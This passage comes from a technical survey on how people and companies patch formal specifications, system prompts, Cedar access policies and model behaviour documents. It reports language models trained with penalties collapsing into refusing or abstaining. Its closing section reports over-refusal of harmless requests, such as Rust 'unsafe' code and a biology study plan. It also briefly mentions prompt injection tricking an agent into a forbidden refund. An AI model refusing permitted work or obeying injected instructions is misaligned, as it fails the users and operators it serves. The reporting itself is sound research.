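After the fourth penalty, the best policy is to ignore every request. Removing any one of the four penalties would make deliveries worthwhile again, much as removing one clause from a core removes the fault. After adding each penalty, designers can catch this problem by comparing the scores of the runs they want with the score for doing nothing.

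Choosing the penalty sizes is difficult. If a penalty is too small, the robot will break the rule whenever the gain is larger. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) shows that some fixed penalty will always prevent this if the possible gain has a limit, but that no fixed penalty will if it doesn't. But a penalty that is large enough acts like a hard clause, so a robot with a huge penalty for moving near people won't back away from them either. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) restates a known result that, in the standard setting, the problem with such a penalty has the same solutions as the strictly constrained one. *CSPO* (2026) adds that penalty methods often need large coefficients, which can make deep reinforcement learning overly conservative.

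Experiments with language models have produced this kind of inaction. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems, with a penalty for each step that caused an error and no reward for finishing. Success fell to about zero in all three runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. They also tried general rules such as "confirm before calling" on simulated airline customer service, and the model soon stopped making the risky calls. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures avoided the collapse, but on average they did no better than rewarding the outcome alone.

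Penalties did work when the reward for success stayed in place. On command-line tasks, a penalty for destructive commands cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. Li and Shi recommend penalizing specific, checkable actions and never a lack of progress, keeping the outcome as the main reward, and rewarding the compliant alternative. For the robot in the aisle, that would mean rewarding it for backing away as well as penalizing it for driving at people. The model in the command-line tests solved only about one task in ten with or without the penalty, so the method's effect on a capable agent is less clear.

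Training can also end in inaction even when another policy would score higher. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study a scoring rule meant to discourage false answers. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If a model is right with probability q, its expected score from answering is (1 + λ)q − λ, so answering scores better on average than declining when q is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4.5, the threshold is about 82%.

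Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Answering earns 0.45 on average for the first half and −2.3 for the second. The model would average −0.925 by answering everything, 0 by answering nothing, and 0.225 by answering only the first half. The last policy is best, but training may not find it. Answering everything loses points, so training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, even on questions it usually gets right. As the probability of answering approaches zero, the learning signal that could bring good answers back fades. The usual term that keeps a model close to its original behaviour fades too, because both contain the same factor, which approaches zero.

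Che and colleagues prove this for a simplified class of models and leave open whether it holds for ordinary transformers. But when they tested a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, it stopped answering questions it could still solve within the first ten update steps of training. The average reward rises towards zero as this happens, so the training curve looks like progress, and designers will miss the collapse unless they also log how often the model answers. The proposed fix is to have the model answer every question during training and state its confidence, with a score that rewards accurate confidence, and to apply the threshold only when the model is deployed.

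## Avoiding the errors people make when they patch

Many faults in patched specifications begin when someone writes a clause that doesn't mean what they intended, or repairs one fault and creates another. Few researchers have watched people do this. The fullest account comes from Ma'ayan and Maoz, who followed 20 senior computer science undergraduates through a 13-week course. More than half had student jobs as software engineers, but none had a background in formal methods.

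### Ten teams and 88 specifications

The students spent four weeks learning Spectra, the specification language and synthesizer. They then worked in pairs for nine weeks on four tasks: a robot that drives around obstacles, a patrolling robot, a vacuum cleaner that manages its own energy, and the traffic lights at a junction. Their teachers explained what specifications mean but left out how the synthesizer works, to see how ordinary software engineers would cope with it. Ma'ayan and Maoz collected 599 versions of 88 specifications and 2,809 Slack messages. They sorted the comments by theme and compared them with the specifications the students were discussing.

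Of the versions that students committed to their repositories, 12% were unrealizable, compared with 40% in SPECVER25, the later student corpus. SPECVER25's rate is probably higher because it logged versions as students ran the tools, whereas people tend to commit a version once it works. Even so, all ten teams reported unrealizability, and it came up 242 times, in about a tenth of all discussions.

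Five teams found that a small change to one statement could make a realizable specification unrealizable. One team noticed that the counter for the vacuum cleaner's tank kept changing throughout a run, so they added a guarantee that it could change only in certain states. This made the specification unrealizable, and they couldn't fix it.

Another team working on the junction found that one repair led to another. They wanted cars from the south to be able to drive straight ahead eventually. The first unrealizable core helped them see that permanent fog would prevent this, so they assumed that fog is absent infinitely often. Permanent roadworks still made the specification unrealizable, so they assumed that roadworks are absent infinitely often too. A third core helped them see that roadworks could follow fog. If the two alternate forever, each is absent infinitely often but the road is never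 clear. The aisle robot failed in a similar way when a person was present at every other step. Assuming that infinitely many steps have neither fog nor roadworks would exclude this pattern and make the first two assumptions redundant.

The students found the cores very helpful here, but a core of guarantees shows only which guarantees conflict. The team still had to decide whether to assume better weather or let cars wait in the fog, and in the first two rounds they assumed better weather.

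Six teams also wrote assumptions that were not well-separated, meaning that the system could force the environment to break them. The synthesizer still produced a controller, so the teams often discovered the problem only by watching the controller misbehave. One team's controller met none of its guarantees. Another team had assumed that a robot's engine problem is gone when the robot reaches its starting point. The environment sets the engine signal before the robot chooses its next position, so the signal can't depend on whether the robot is about to arrive. The robot could therefore break the assumption by returning to its starting point with a faulty engine. The students fixed this by moving the engine's recovery to the step after the robot arrives.

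Four teams had trouble distinguishing the system's role from the environment's, especially in the first weeks. Two of them wrote assumptions where they needed guarantees. One team's robot kept visiting targets despite a faulty engine, because they had written the rule that should have sent it home as an assumption. The other team made the mistake in their controller's "freeze" mode. Their specification remained realizable and well-separated, so neither check helped them find it.

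All the participants eventually found bugs in specifications that were realizable, well-separated and, as far as they knew, correct. Their most common test was random simulation. One team reported that some faults appeared only once in many runs, so the team had believed that everything worked.

The students were beginners at one university, using one tool for a graded course, and the study had no comparison group. It is therefore better evidence of the kinds of error people make than of how often professionals make them.

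### When the explanation is too big to read

Counterstrategies and cores are supposed to explain why a specification fails, and in many cases they did. They were harder to use on larger specifications. One team got a counterstrategy with over 200 states. It also got a strategy with over 150 states for breaking a set of assumptions, and called that strategy "quite impossible to follow". Another team had been using cores to decide which statements to alter before checking again. This stopped working when a core contained 14 guarantees from all over the specification and each check took at least half an hour. The team wrote that the delay "forces us to rely less on the checks".

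Some teams disabled blocks of the specification and restored them in different orders until the conflict reappeared, which amounts to searching for a core by hand. Others gave up on understanding the fault and rewrote the clause until the synthesizer accepted it. One team added a trigger, a construct that requires a response after a described sequence of events, and their specification became unrealizable. They couldn't see why, even with the core. Replacing the trigger with a counter and an extra variable fixed the problem, and they kept the change without knowing what had been wrong.

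Rewriting by trial and error is risky because weakening a requirement is an easy way to restore realizability. If nobody knows why the old clause failed, a realizable replacement may have fixed a mistake or dropped the part of the requirement that mattered. The students' new clause may well have been fine, but they would need examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour to tell.

Ma'ayan and Maoz suggest that one concrete path to a dead end might help engineers more than a complete counterstrategy, even though it leaves out the environment's other options. They did not test this, but some related evidence comes from a large study that compared several kinds of hint for students learning Alloy, another specification language. Only hints that gave the precise location of an error improved the students' immediate performance, and no hint improved retention. Alcino Cunha presented the study at a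 September 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, and Chechik, Kang and colleagues summarize the seminar in *Specification Engineering*. If the finding carries over to synthesis, designers should look at a short core before a counterstrategy.

### Working in increments or in modules

After building about ten Lego robots, Maoz and Ringert listed the availability of an adequate development process among the main challenges in *On the Software Engineering Challenges of Applying Reactive Synthesis to Robotics* (2018). In *Developing a Practical Reactive Synthesis Tool* (2016), Ryzhyk and Walker drew on their experience building Termite, a synthesizer for software developers, and recommended developing specifications incrementally so that people can debug them. Because this advice came from the tool's makers, it needed testing on other people.

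In *Exploring Development Methods for Reactive Synthesis Specifications* (2025), which Chechik and colleagues summarize, Ma'ayan, Maoz and Ringert adapted two software development methods for writing specifications. The incremental method grows a specification in steps, and the modular method divides it into parts. Participants developed specifications with the two methods. The researchers analysed the participants' messages and the logs of their development software, and independent experts reviewed the final specifications.

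| Aspect | Method that did better |
|---|---|
| Ease of planning | Modular |
| Synthesis time | Modular |
| Number of unrealizability problems | Modular |
| Speed of debugging | Modular |
| Ease and naturalness of use | Incremental |
| Ease of validation during development | Incremental |

The study was exploratory, so these tendencies still need a controlled test, but they are plausible. A small module has fewer clauses that can conflict, and its checks finish sooner. Writers who build a specification in steps can run it at every stage and see early whether it does what they want.

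People patch incrementally because they are responding to something they have just seen. Designers could still borrow from the modular method by keeping the clauses for movement, deliveries and the horn in separate groups and checking the affected group first. They would then have to check the whole specification too, because clauses that are harmless on their own can be unrealizable together, as the aisle robot's two patches showed.

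In their 2023 study, Ma'ayan and Maoz proposed a more specific incremental routine, in which engineers add a few guarantees and restore realizability by adding assumptions before continuing. This keeps each fault close to the edit that caused it. But it also makes adding an assumption the standard response to every failure, so each round needs to check for well-separation and confirm that every intended situation can still occur. They also suggested that engineers could write all the assumptions first, check whether they are well-separated, and then add the guarantees. The 2025 comparison covered only the incremental and modular methods.

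### Misreading a single formula

Some errors arise before clauses interact. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports three written surveys and one round of think-aloud sessions, run over two years, on how learners and researchers understand LTL. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether given traces satisfied given formulas. The most common source of errors was translating English into LTL, which is what anyone writing a patch has to do. Some participants left out G, as if a formula applied at every step without it. Others misread the strong "until" operator, U, as the weak one, W. The formula a U b requires b to happen eventually, while a W b also allows a to hold forever without b ever happening.

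In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people understand specifications in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for real-valued signals. The 62 participants, only some of whom knew formal methods, judged whether sets of constraints would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a grid-based game of capture the flag. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to accept specifications, so they did better on valid ones than on invalid ones. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those familiar with formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

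Neither experiment asked participants to revise an existing specification. But a patch usually reaches a reviewer as a formula with a plausible explanation, and a reviewer inclined to accept it will probably miss some errors. A reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence that a patch is right, even if the reviewer knows the logic well.

Formulas can be hard to read even without temporal operators. Maoz and Ilia Shevrin measured how quickly and accurately 181 participants worked with 59 Boolean formulas. According to the summary in Chechik and colleagues, removing negation symbols and reducing the number of operators were among the changes that helped most. Patches tend to make formulas harder to read, since each exception adds an operator and often a negation. Suppose the aisle robot's ban on moving near people, G(h → ¬m), is patched with exceptions for backing away (b) and for fire (f).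 The result, G((h ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬f) → ¬m), has three negations. The equivalent formula G((h ∧ m) → (b ∨ f)) has none, and means "whenever the robot moves near a person, it is backing away or there is a fire".

### Seven errors and how to catch them

The next table lists errors that are likely in a patch. Students in the 2023 course made the first two, and participants in the LTL surveys made the next two. The last three are inferences from how clauses combine, and none of these studies measured them in patches. In the second row, the input e means there is an engine problem, and the output o means the robot is at its starting point.

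| Error | Written | Meant | What detects it here |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assumption in place of a guarantee | Assume G(h → ¬m) | Guarantee G(h → ¬m) | Well-separation check |
| The wrong step | Assume G(o → ¬e) | Assume G(o → X ¬e) | Well-separation check |
| A missing G | h → ¬m | G(h → ¬m) | Replaying the recorded bad trace |
| A strong operator in place of a weak one | ¬s U r | ¬s W r | Realizability check |
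| A conjunction in place of an implication | G(h ∧ ¬m) | G(h → ¬m) | Realizability check |
| An exception on the wrong clause | G((h ∧ ¬f) → ¬m), G(r → F d) | G(h → ¬m), G((r ∧ ¬f) → F d) | Asking whether F(h ∧ m) is possible |
| A new clause in place of a change | G(h → ¬m), G((h ∧ m) → b) | G((h ∧ m) → b) | Redundancy check, or a wanted trace |

Without G, the ban on moving near people applies only at the first step, step 0. The specification stays realizable, so the designers won't notice the mistake unless they replay the run that prompted the patch. The person doesn't enter until step 1, so that run satisfies the faulty clause.

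The patch in the fourth row responds to complaints about the horn, s. The designers want no horn before the first request, but U also requires a request to arrive, and the robot can't make anyone send one. In the counterstrategy, the environment never sends a request. A designer who mistakes this for a missing assumption may add F r, "a request comes eventually", which restores realizability but leaves the error in place. The opposite mistake, writing ¬m W t instead of ¬m U t, doesn't make the specification unrealizable, but it lets the robot skip its self-test for as long as it stands still.

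G(h ∧ ¬m) requires a person to be in the aisle at every step, so the environment can violate it at once by leaving the aisle empty. The reverse error, an implication under F, is harder to notice. To require the horn to sound near a person at least once, designers need F(h ∧ s), because F(h → s) holds as soon as the aisle is empty. One of Dokhanchi and colleagues' respondents made this mistake with the vehicle's speed.

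In the sixth row, the designers want the robot to ignore requests made during a fire. They attach the exception to the clause about people, so the robot must still serve those requests and may now move near people while the alarm sounds. A realizability check won't catch the error, because weakening a guarantee can't make the specification unrealizable. Replaying the old bad run won't catch it either, because the alarm was off in that run and the specification still rejects it. The query F(h ∧ m) reveals the error because the edit allows movement near a person, which was previously impossible.

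The error in the last row comes from treating a permission as one more rule. An added guarantee can only take options away, so permitting something requires weakening an existing clause. If the designers want to let the robot back away from people, but they add a clause about backing away and leave the old ban in place, the new clause is redundant from the start and the robot still isn't allowed to move.

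These checks may not work on other examples. The team that confused assumptions with guarantees in its "freeze" mode still passed the well-separation check, so it is also worth asking who controls the signals in each new assumption.

### Which remedies have been tested

Making small edits and checking after each one has the most support from practice. Four of the ten teams adopted this routine without being told to, and one compared it to test-driven development, in which programmers write a failing test and then the code that passes it. The routine works only when checks are fast, as the team whose checks took half an hour found. Ma'ayan and colleagues suggest that their method for reusing earlier results could support a continuous display of whether the specification is realizable, but they have not built one. Their method also saves the least time when someone adds a guarantee to a working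 specification.

None of these studies tested whether recording a reason for every clause reduces errors. Ma'ayan and Maoz asked all their participants for descriptive commit messages, so they had no comparison group. Reasons are still worth recording, because a formula doesn't show what prompted it. For G(h → X ¬m), the designers could record that the robot clipped somebody's heel when it set off at the first clear reading, attach that run, and note that the clause relies on the aisle being clear for two steps in a row. If they later fit a better sensor, they can tell whether the clause is still needed. Ma'ayan and colleagues propose comparing versions automatically to suggest commit messages and help reviewers. Such a tool could report that an edit weakened a guarantee, but a person would have to add the reason for the edit.

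In 2023 Ma'ayan, Maoz and Ringert also published a preliminary catalogue of anti-patterns, which are recurring features of temporal specifications that suggest poor quality. They drew it from their teaching, public repositories and earlier literature. They left the tools for later work, but the catalogue gives reviewers something to look for. There is better evidence for a related remedy from Maoz and Shevrin, who used their results on Boolean formulas to develop a score for reading difficulty and a program that rewrites formulas to lower it. A follow-up experiment with 57 participants gave strong evidence that the rewritten formulas are easier to understand. No one yet knows whether easier formulas lead to fewer bad patches.

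Pattern languages let people choose a named template, such as "a response follows every request", and fill in the signals. The best-known set is by Matthew Dwyer and colleagues, and Spectra includes most of it. The students in the 2023 course used a median of fewer than two patterns per specification in every task. One team couldn't tell whether "P becomes true after Q" meant that P becomes true at the current step or the next, or whether P then stays true for one step or forever. Another team found that patterns always made its specifications unrealizable and stopped using them. A third gave up on a pattern but immediately understood the operator "once", which refers to the past. At Dagstuhl, Maoz said that very little research has examined the usability of patterns or unrealizable cores. Until there is more research, designers who use a pattern should test it on a few short traces, including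 one where the event happens at the first step and one where it never happens.

The Dagstuhl working groups mostly proposed research. They asked for better support for rewriting specifications, benchmarks of representative tasks for comparing tools, and ways to change one part of a large specification without redoing every proof. The group on quality noted that the field has no shared definition of a good specification and that validation is rarely taught. Validation can also take a lot of work. Pamela Zave, a member of the group, reported that 62% of the code in her formal model of network architecture is there only to validate the model.

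Temporal logic sketching, which Daniel Neider presented at the same seminar, suits patching particularly well. An engineer writes the part of a formula they are sure of and leaves gaps, which an algorithm fills so that the formula agrees with examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. The aisle robot's designers could write G((h ∧ ?) → ¬m) and supply runs in which the robot drives at people and runs in which it backs away. With the signal b available, ¬b would fit the gap. Other conditions might fit the same few examples, so somebody would still have to check the result. The summary of the talk describes algorithms and complexity results, but no tests with engineers.

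The group on language models considered them useful for drafting, translating and explaining specifications, but strongly rejected using them for verification. It recommended comparing the output of different models, because a single model that writes both the code and the specification may make the same mistake in both. Mauricio Castillo-Effen reported preliminary results from a design exercise for search-and-rescue drones, which he gave to people and to AI agents. The agents produced well-formed specifications but lost track of context and settled details too early. Newer models may do better, but the concern also applies to patches, because a model given one bad run and a list of clauses can write a valid formula without any information about what the designers wanted to keep.

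## Checking written rules and access policies for AI systems

Companies that build on language models also patch their rules, mostly in English. Developers write behaviour documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, to describe how they want their models to act, and use them in training. A system prompt contains the instructions a business gives a model before any user writes to it. If the model is an agent that calls software tools, for example to look up orders or pay refunds, an access policy determines which calls are allowed. After an incident, somebody usually adds a rule to one of these texts.

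OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* calls many prompts "living documents" that different people constantly update. It includes a template for patching them, in which the user pastes in a prompt, describes the wanted and unwanted behaviour, and asks the model for minimal edits that keep as much of the old text as possible. Several early users put the resulting revisions into production. With this template, the user asks the model how to fix one failure, but not whether the new text agrees with the rest of the prompt.

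### A scheduling prompt that contradicts itself

The guide's example of a bad prompt is for an assistant that books medical appointments. OpenAI points out two conflicts:

- The assistant must never schedule an appointment without the patient's explicit consent in the chart. But in the two most urgent categories, it must assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient.
- The assistant must look up the patient's profile before doing anything else. But if the symptoms suggest an emergency, it must immediately tell the patient to call 911.

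OpenAI fixed the second conflict by adding an exception to skip the lookup in an emergency. For the first, it changed "without contacting the patient" to "after informing the patient", which doesn't fully remove the conflict. Let u mean that the case is urgent, i that the assistant has informed the patient, c that the chart records consent, and b that the assistant books a slot. The rules are now b → c and (u ∧ i) → b. If an urgent patient has been told about the booking but hasn't agreed to it, u and i are true and c is false, so no value of b satisfies both rules. Another sentence in the prompt has the assistant hold a slot tentatively when consent is unknown, but it doesn't cover a patient who has refused.

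### What carries over to rules without formal semantics

All four failures can also occur in rules written in prose. The scheduling prompt contradicts itself in some circumstances. A rule that the assistant must always get the user to confirm the problem is solved is unrealizable, because the user can leave without answering. A rule about confirming refunds above $1,000 is vacuous if another rule bans refunds above $500. A ban on "unsafe" material is over-restrictive if it stops a model from helping with ordinary code.

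The methods for finding these failures carry over less well. A solver can search all the traces that comply with an LTL formula because the formula determines exactly which ones do, but nobody can compute the set of conversations that comply with a page of English. A reviewer may find a contradiction in a prompt but can't prove that there are none, and can only guess which sentences form a core. Even the conflict over emergencies depends on how the prompt is interpreted. The assistant must direct the patient to call 911 "immediately before any scheduling step". If that only means "before scheduling", the assistant can look up the profile, give the emergency advice and then schedule, without breaking either rule.

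The monotonicity arguments fail as well. A new guarantee can only shrink the set of compliant behaviours, but a new sentence in a prompt can make a model worse at following an old one. The effect of a sentence also depends on the model. The code editor Cursor had a prompt that told earlier models to be thorough when gathering information. GPT-5 was already thorough, and on small tasks the instruction often made it search repeatedly when it could have relied on what it knew, so Cursor softened the wording. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* similarly advises developers to revisit instructions like "be concise", because the newer model writes more concisely by default. Developers therefore need to rerun their tests whenever they change the model, even if the prompt stays the same.

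### Permits and prohibitions in Cedar

Access policies can avoid these problems if their language has exact semantics. Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids requests that meet certain conditions. According to AWS's *PolicyDefinition*, the system denies every request that no policy permits, and a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy. The order of the policies doesn't matter.

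AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how businesses can apply this to agents. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against the policies. Even if a malicious message tricks the model into attempting a forbidden refund, the gateway will reject the call.

The gateway can always comply with its policies by denying a request, so enforcement can't become contradictory or unrealizable. Conflicts between policies instead leave permissions with no effect or prevent an agent from doing its job.

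AWS gives this example of two policies about refunds:

- Permit refunds under $100 for gold customers.
- Forbid refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers.

Let g and p mean that the customer is gold or platinum, and let x be the refund in dollars. A request goes through if it satisfies

(g ∧ x < 100) ∧ ¬((g ∨ p) ∧ x < 500).

The first bracket requires g to be true, so the second part can hold only if x is at least 500. But x must also be below 100, so no request satisfies the formula and the permit has no effect. Larger refunds fail too, because nothing permits them. If these are the only policies, nobody can get a refund.

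Adding another permit, for example one for refunds under $50, won't get gold customers their refunds, because a forbid overrides any permit. The designers have to change the forbid, whose author probably meant it to apply to refunds of $500 or more.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source tool that finds such errors. It looks for four problems within a set of policies:

- A shadowed permit has no effect because another permit already allows everything it allows.
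- A permit with an impossible condition can never allow anything.
- A forbid override occurs when a forbid blocks everything that a permit allows.
- A complete denial occurs when the policies reject every request of a certain kind.

The next table applies these definitions to three versions of the forbid, with the permit unchanged.

| Refunds that the forbid covers | Gold refunds that go through | Problems under AWS's definitions |
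|---|---|---|
| Under $500 | None | Forbid override and complete denial |
| $50 or more | Under $50 | None |
| $500 or more | Under $100 | None |

In the middle row, the forbid cancels half of what the permit was meant to allow, but this isn't a forbid override because the permit still has some effect. In the last row, the forbid is redundant because no permit covers refunds that large, but it is worth keeping in case someone later permits them.

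The tool finds these problems by translating the policies into a formula like the one above and passing it to an SMT solver, a satisfiability solver that also handles numbers and text. In another of AWS's examples, a permit requires the customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". The author meant "or", and the solver shows that no request can meet the condition. The opposite mistake is to permit orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which allows every order.

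These results are reliable only if the translation into formulas is correct. Torlak (2026) warns in *SymCert* that subtle mistakes in the encoding can silently invalidate an analysis and are hard to catch by testing. Cedar's developers therefore wrote the translator in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, and proved that it preserves the meaning of the policies.

### Comparing policies before and after an edit

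The tool can also compare a new set of policies with the old one. It reports whether the new set is equivalent, more permissive or less permissive, or whether each set allows something the other doesn't. This comparison would catch the partly cancelled permit in the refund example.

AWS illustrates policy comparison with a photo-sharing service. The original policy lets people view their own photos and lets everyone view PNG and JPEG files that aren't private. A developer splits it into three simpler policies: permit owners to view their photos, permit everyone to view PNG and JPEG files, and forbid access to private files. The comparison shows that the new version, though it looks equivalent, is less permissive because owners can no longer see their own private photos. Replacing the separate forbid with "unless the photo is private" in the permit for image files makes the two versions equivalent.

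An edit can also loosen a policy by accident. Suppose a bulk discount applies to orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products, and someone changes the exception to "unless they include limited-edition products and the order is for more than 200 items". This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks stricter.

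AgentCore, AWS's platform for agents, can run checks like these after every edit. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, its strict setting analyses each new or changed policy together with all existing ones. It rejects the edit if it finds a policy that is ineffective, too permissive or too restrictive. The other setting checks only that the policy refers to real tools and parameters, so it would accept the forbid policy that blocked every refund.

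Cedar has no memory of earlier calls, so even a correct policy evaluates each call separately. An agent with a limit of $100 per refund can pay the same customer $99 ten times, unless the application keeps a running total and supplies it with each request. For an ordering rule, such as "check the customer's identity before paying a refund", the application must also record what has already happened.

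Enforcing a policy also doesn't check whether the information in a call is true. In the discount example, the customer's tier comes from a sign-in token that the model can't change, but the model supplies the product types. If it leaves "limited edition" off the list, the exception won't apply. Developers can avoid this by having the tool look up the products itself.

### Checking a model's answers against business rules

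Cedar controls what an agent does, but a customer-service model can also cause harm by giving a wrong answer. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, offers Automated Reasoning checks for this purpose. A business uploads a document, such as an employee handbook, and the service extracts if-then rules from it. As AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains, checking an answer then takes two steps:

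1. Language models translate the question and answer into logic. The result consists of premises, which describe the situation, and claims, which the answer makes about it.
2. A solver tests the claims against the rules.

Suppose full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave. An employee says they work full-time and have been there for 18 months, and the model answers that they are eligible. The employee's statements are the premises, and the model's answer is the claim, which the solver confirms.

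| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| VALID | The claim follows from the premises and rules. |
| INVALID | The claim contradicts the premises and rules. |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false, depending on something the answer doesn't mention. |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict one another or the rules, or the rules themselves conflict. |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The language models disagreed too much about what the text means. |

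IMPOSSIBLE has to be a separate result because contradictory premises logically imply every claim. With such premises, a checker that tested only whether the claim follows would approve any answer. The aisle robot's contradictory assumptions had the same effect.

AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives an example of two conflicting rules: full-time employees are eligible for leave, and nobody is eligible in their first six months. The rules are satisfiable together, but they conflict for a full-time employee with three months of service. After each build, the service produces a quality report that flags such conflicts, so the writers don't have to think of the right scenario. The report also lists variables that no rule uses and groups of rules that share no variables, which may mean that two rules use different names for the same thing.

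AWS suggests merging the conflicting rules into one that makes full-time employees with more than six months of service eligible for leave. This removes the conflict but also the ban on leave in the first six months, because an if-then rule has no effect when its condition is false. If the model now tells someone with three months of service that they are eligible, the check returns SATISFIABLE when it should return INVALID. The writers should narrow the eligibility rule and keep the ban as a separate rule.

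Another common mistake is writing a rule without a condition, such as "the employee is eligible for leave". The service treats this as true of everybody, so it returns IMPOSSIBLE for any question that mentions an ineligible employee. This mistake resembles writing G(h ∧ ¬m) when the designers mean G(h → ¬m).

### Errors in translating prose into logic

AWS describes the solver's step as mathematically sound but notes that the language models can make errors in the translation. When a test fails, it recommends checking the translation first. Its examples include:

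- The employee says they have worked there for two years, but the translation records two months.
- The rate is 5%, but the translation records 5 where the rules expect 0.05.
- There are two variables for length of service. The translation sets one of them, but the rule uses the other.
- A customer can be either a veteran or a teacher in the translation, so someone who is both creates a contradiction.

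The first error would change the result for the parental leave rule. With 24 months of service, a full-time employee is eligible and the claim is VALID, but with two months the rule doesn't apply and the claim is only SATISFIABLE. If the rules also deny leave to new employees, the solver will reject a correct answer and return a real rule as the reason.

To catch such errors, the service has several language models translate the text independently and counts how many produce logically equivalent results. The business sets the required level of agreement, and a higher threshold gives fewer wrong translations but more TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS results. Hall and Eiers used a similar check on their dialysis requirements, and in both cases agreement doesn't prove that a translation is right. The service's models are especially likely to share a mistake if a variable's description leaves out whether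 it counts months or years. AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation.

The translation can also leave something out. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the result may be VALID. The service will probably list "fake doctor's note" as something it couldn't translate, but the application has to read that list, because the service only reports its findings and doesn't block answers.

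Extracting rules from a document carries the same risks. AWS warns that documents with contradictory statements may not translate cleanly, so a conflict in the document may not appear in the formal rules. The service scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. It also links each rule to the sentences it came from, so someone who knows the document but not formal logic can compare the two.

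AgentCore can also write Cedar policies from plain English. A language model drafts a policy, and the analysis sends it back if, for example, it allows everything, denies everything or contains an impossible condition. The analysis won't catch a draft that sets a limit of $500 when the writer asked for $50, because that policy is still consistent. To catch that error, the writer needs test cases, such as a $200 refund that the policy should reject.

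### Generating requests that bring principles into conflict

Behaviour documents are mostly too broad to turn into rules about refunds and months of service. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for their conflicts by experiment:

1. They took 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, and drew 150,000 random pairs.
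2. Language models wrote a request for each pair that forced a trade-off between the two values, and two more versions in which the user already leaned towards one of them. After filtering, over 410,000 requests remained.
3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests.
4. For each value, a language model wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposing it) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and the researchers used the scale to score every answer automatically.
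5. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever of the two values had the larger one.

One user asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. A model can't both write this as requested and give sound business advice.

The researchers counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A standard deviation can't exceed half the range of the scores, so at this threshold at least two models must differ by three points or more. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly on over 220,000, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

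Different companies may want different behaviour, so disagreement among all twelve models doesn't show that any specification is faulty. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three language models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was also one of the five under test) decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. An answer failed if they found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row of the table covers 1,000 requests.

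| Requests | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

In a finer breakdown, all five models failed on 0.7% of the requests with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most. The researchers argue that if the specification is clear and the models give very different answers, at least one answer should comply. When all of them fail, the specification is a likely cause.

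In one example of a real conflict, OpenAI's models are supposed to assume that users have good intentions but also to withhold dangerous information. If a request could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose, answering may break the second principle and refusing may break the first.

Five models failing to comply doesn't prove that no compliant answer exists. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and Zhang and colleagues say the refusals violate the principle of presenting any point of view. On that reading, a model could have complied by writing the essay. A satisfiability solver would have considered every possible answer instead of only five.

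The judges often disagreed too. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. On average, two judges agreed about 72% of the time, but judges who flagged 40% of answers at random would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). The judges therefore achieved (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, of the possible improvement over chance, which matches the Fleiss' kappa that the paper reports.

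Many of these disagreements came from the wording of the specification. A parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that avoids evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one. One judge, o3, passed the answer because it contained nothing false, but another, Claude 4 Sonnet, failed it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. The specification requires factual accuracy but doesn't say whether an omission can violate it. Writers can therefore use disagreement between judges to find sentences to clarify. The disagreement also makes the failure rates uncertain. All five models failed on 49.4% of the requests with the most disagreement if one judge's flag counts as a failure, but on 9.7% by majority vote.

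### Refusing harmless requests

Some of the disagreements revealed over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a study plan for synthetic biology, which the researchers attribute to an overly cautious filter for biological risks. Several larger models refused to write code using "unsafe" types in Rust, a standard feature of the programming language, while smaller models correctly treated the request as harmless. Bans on dangerous topics can cause such refusals when they are triggered by a word rather than by actual danger. The aisle robot's ban on movement was similarly too broad, since it also stopped the robot from backing away.

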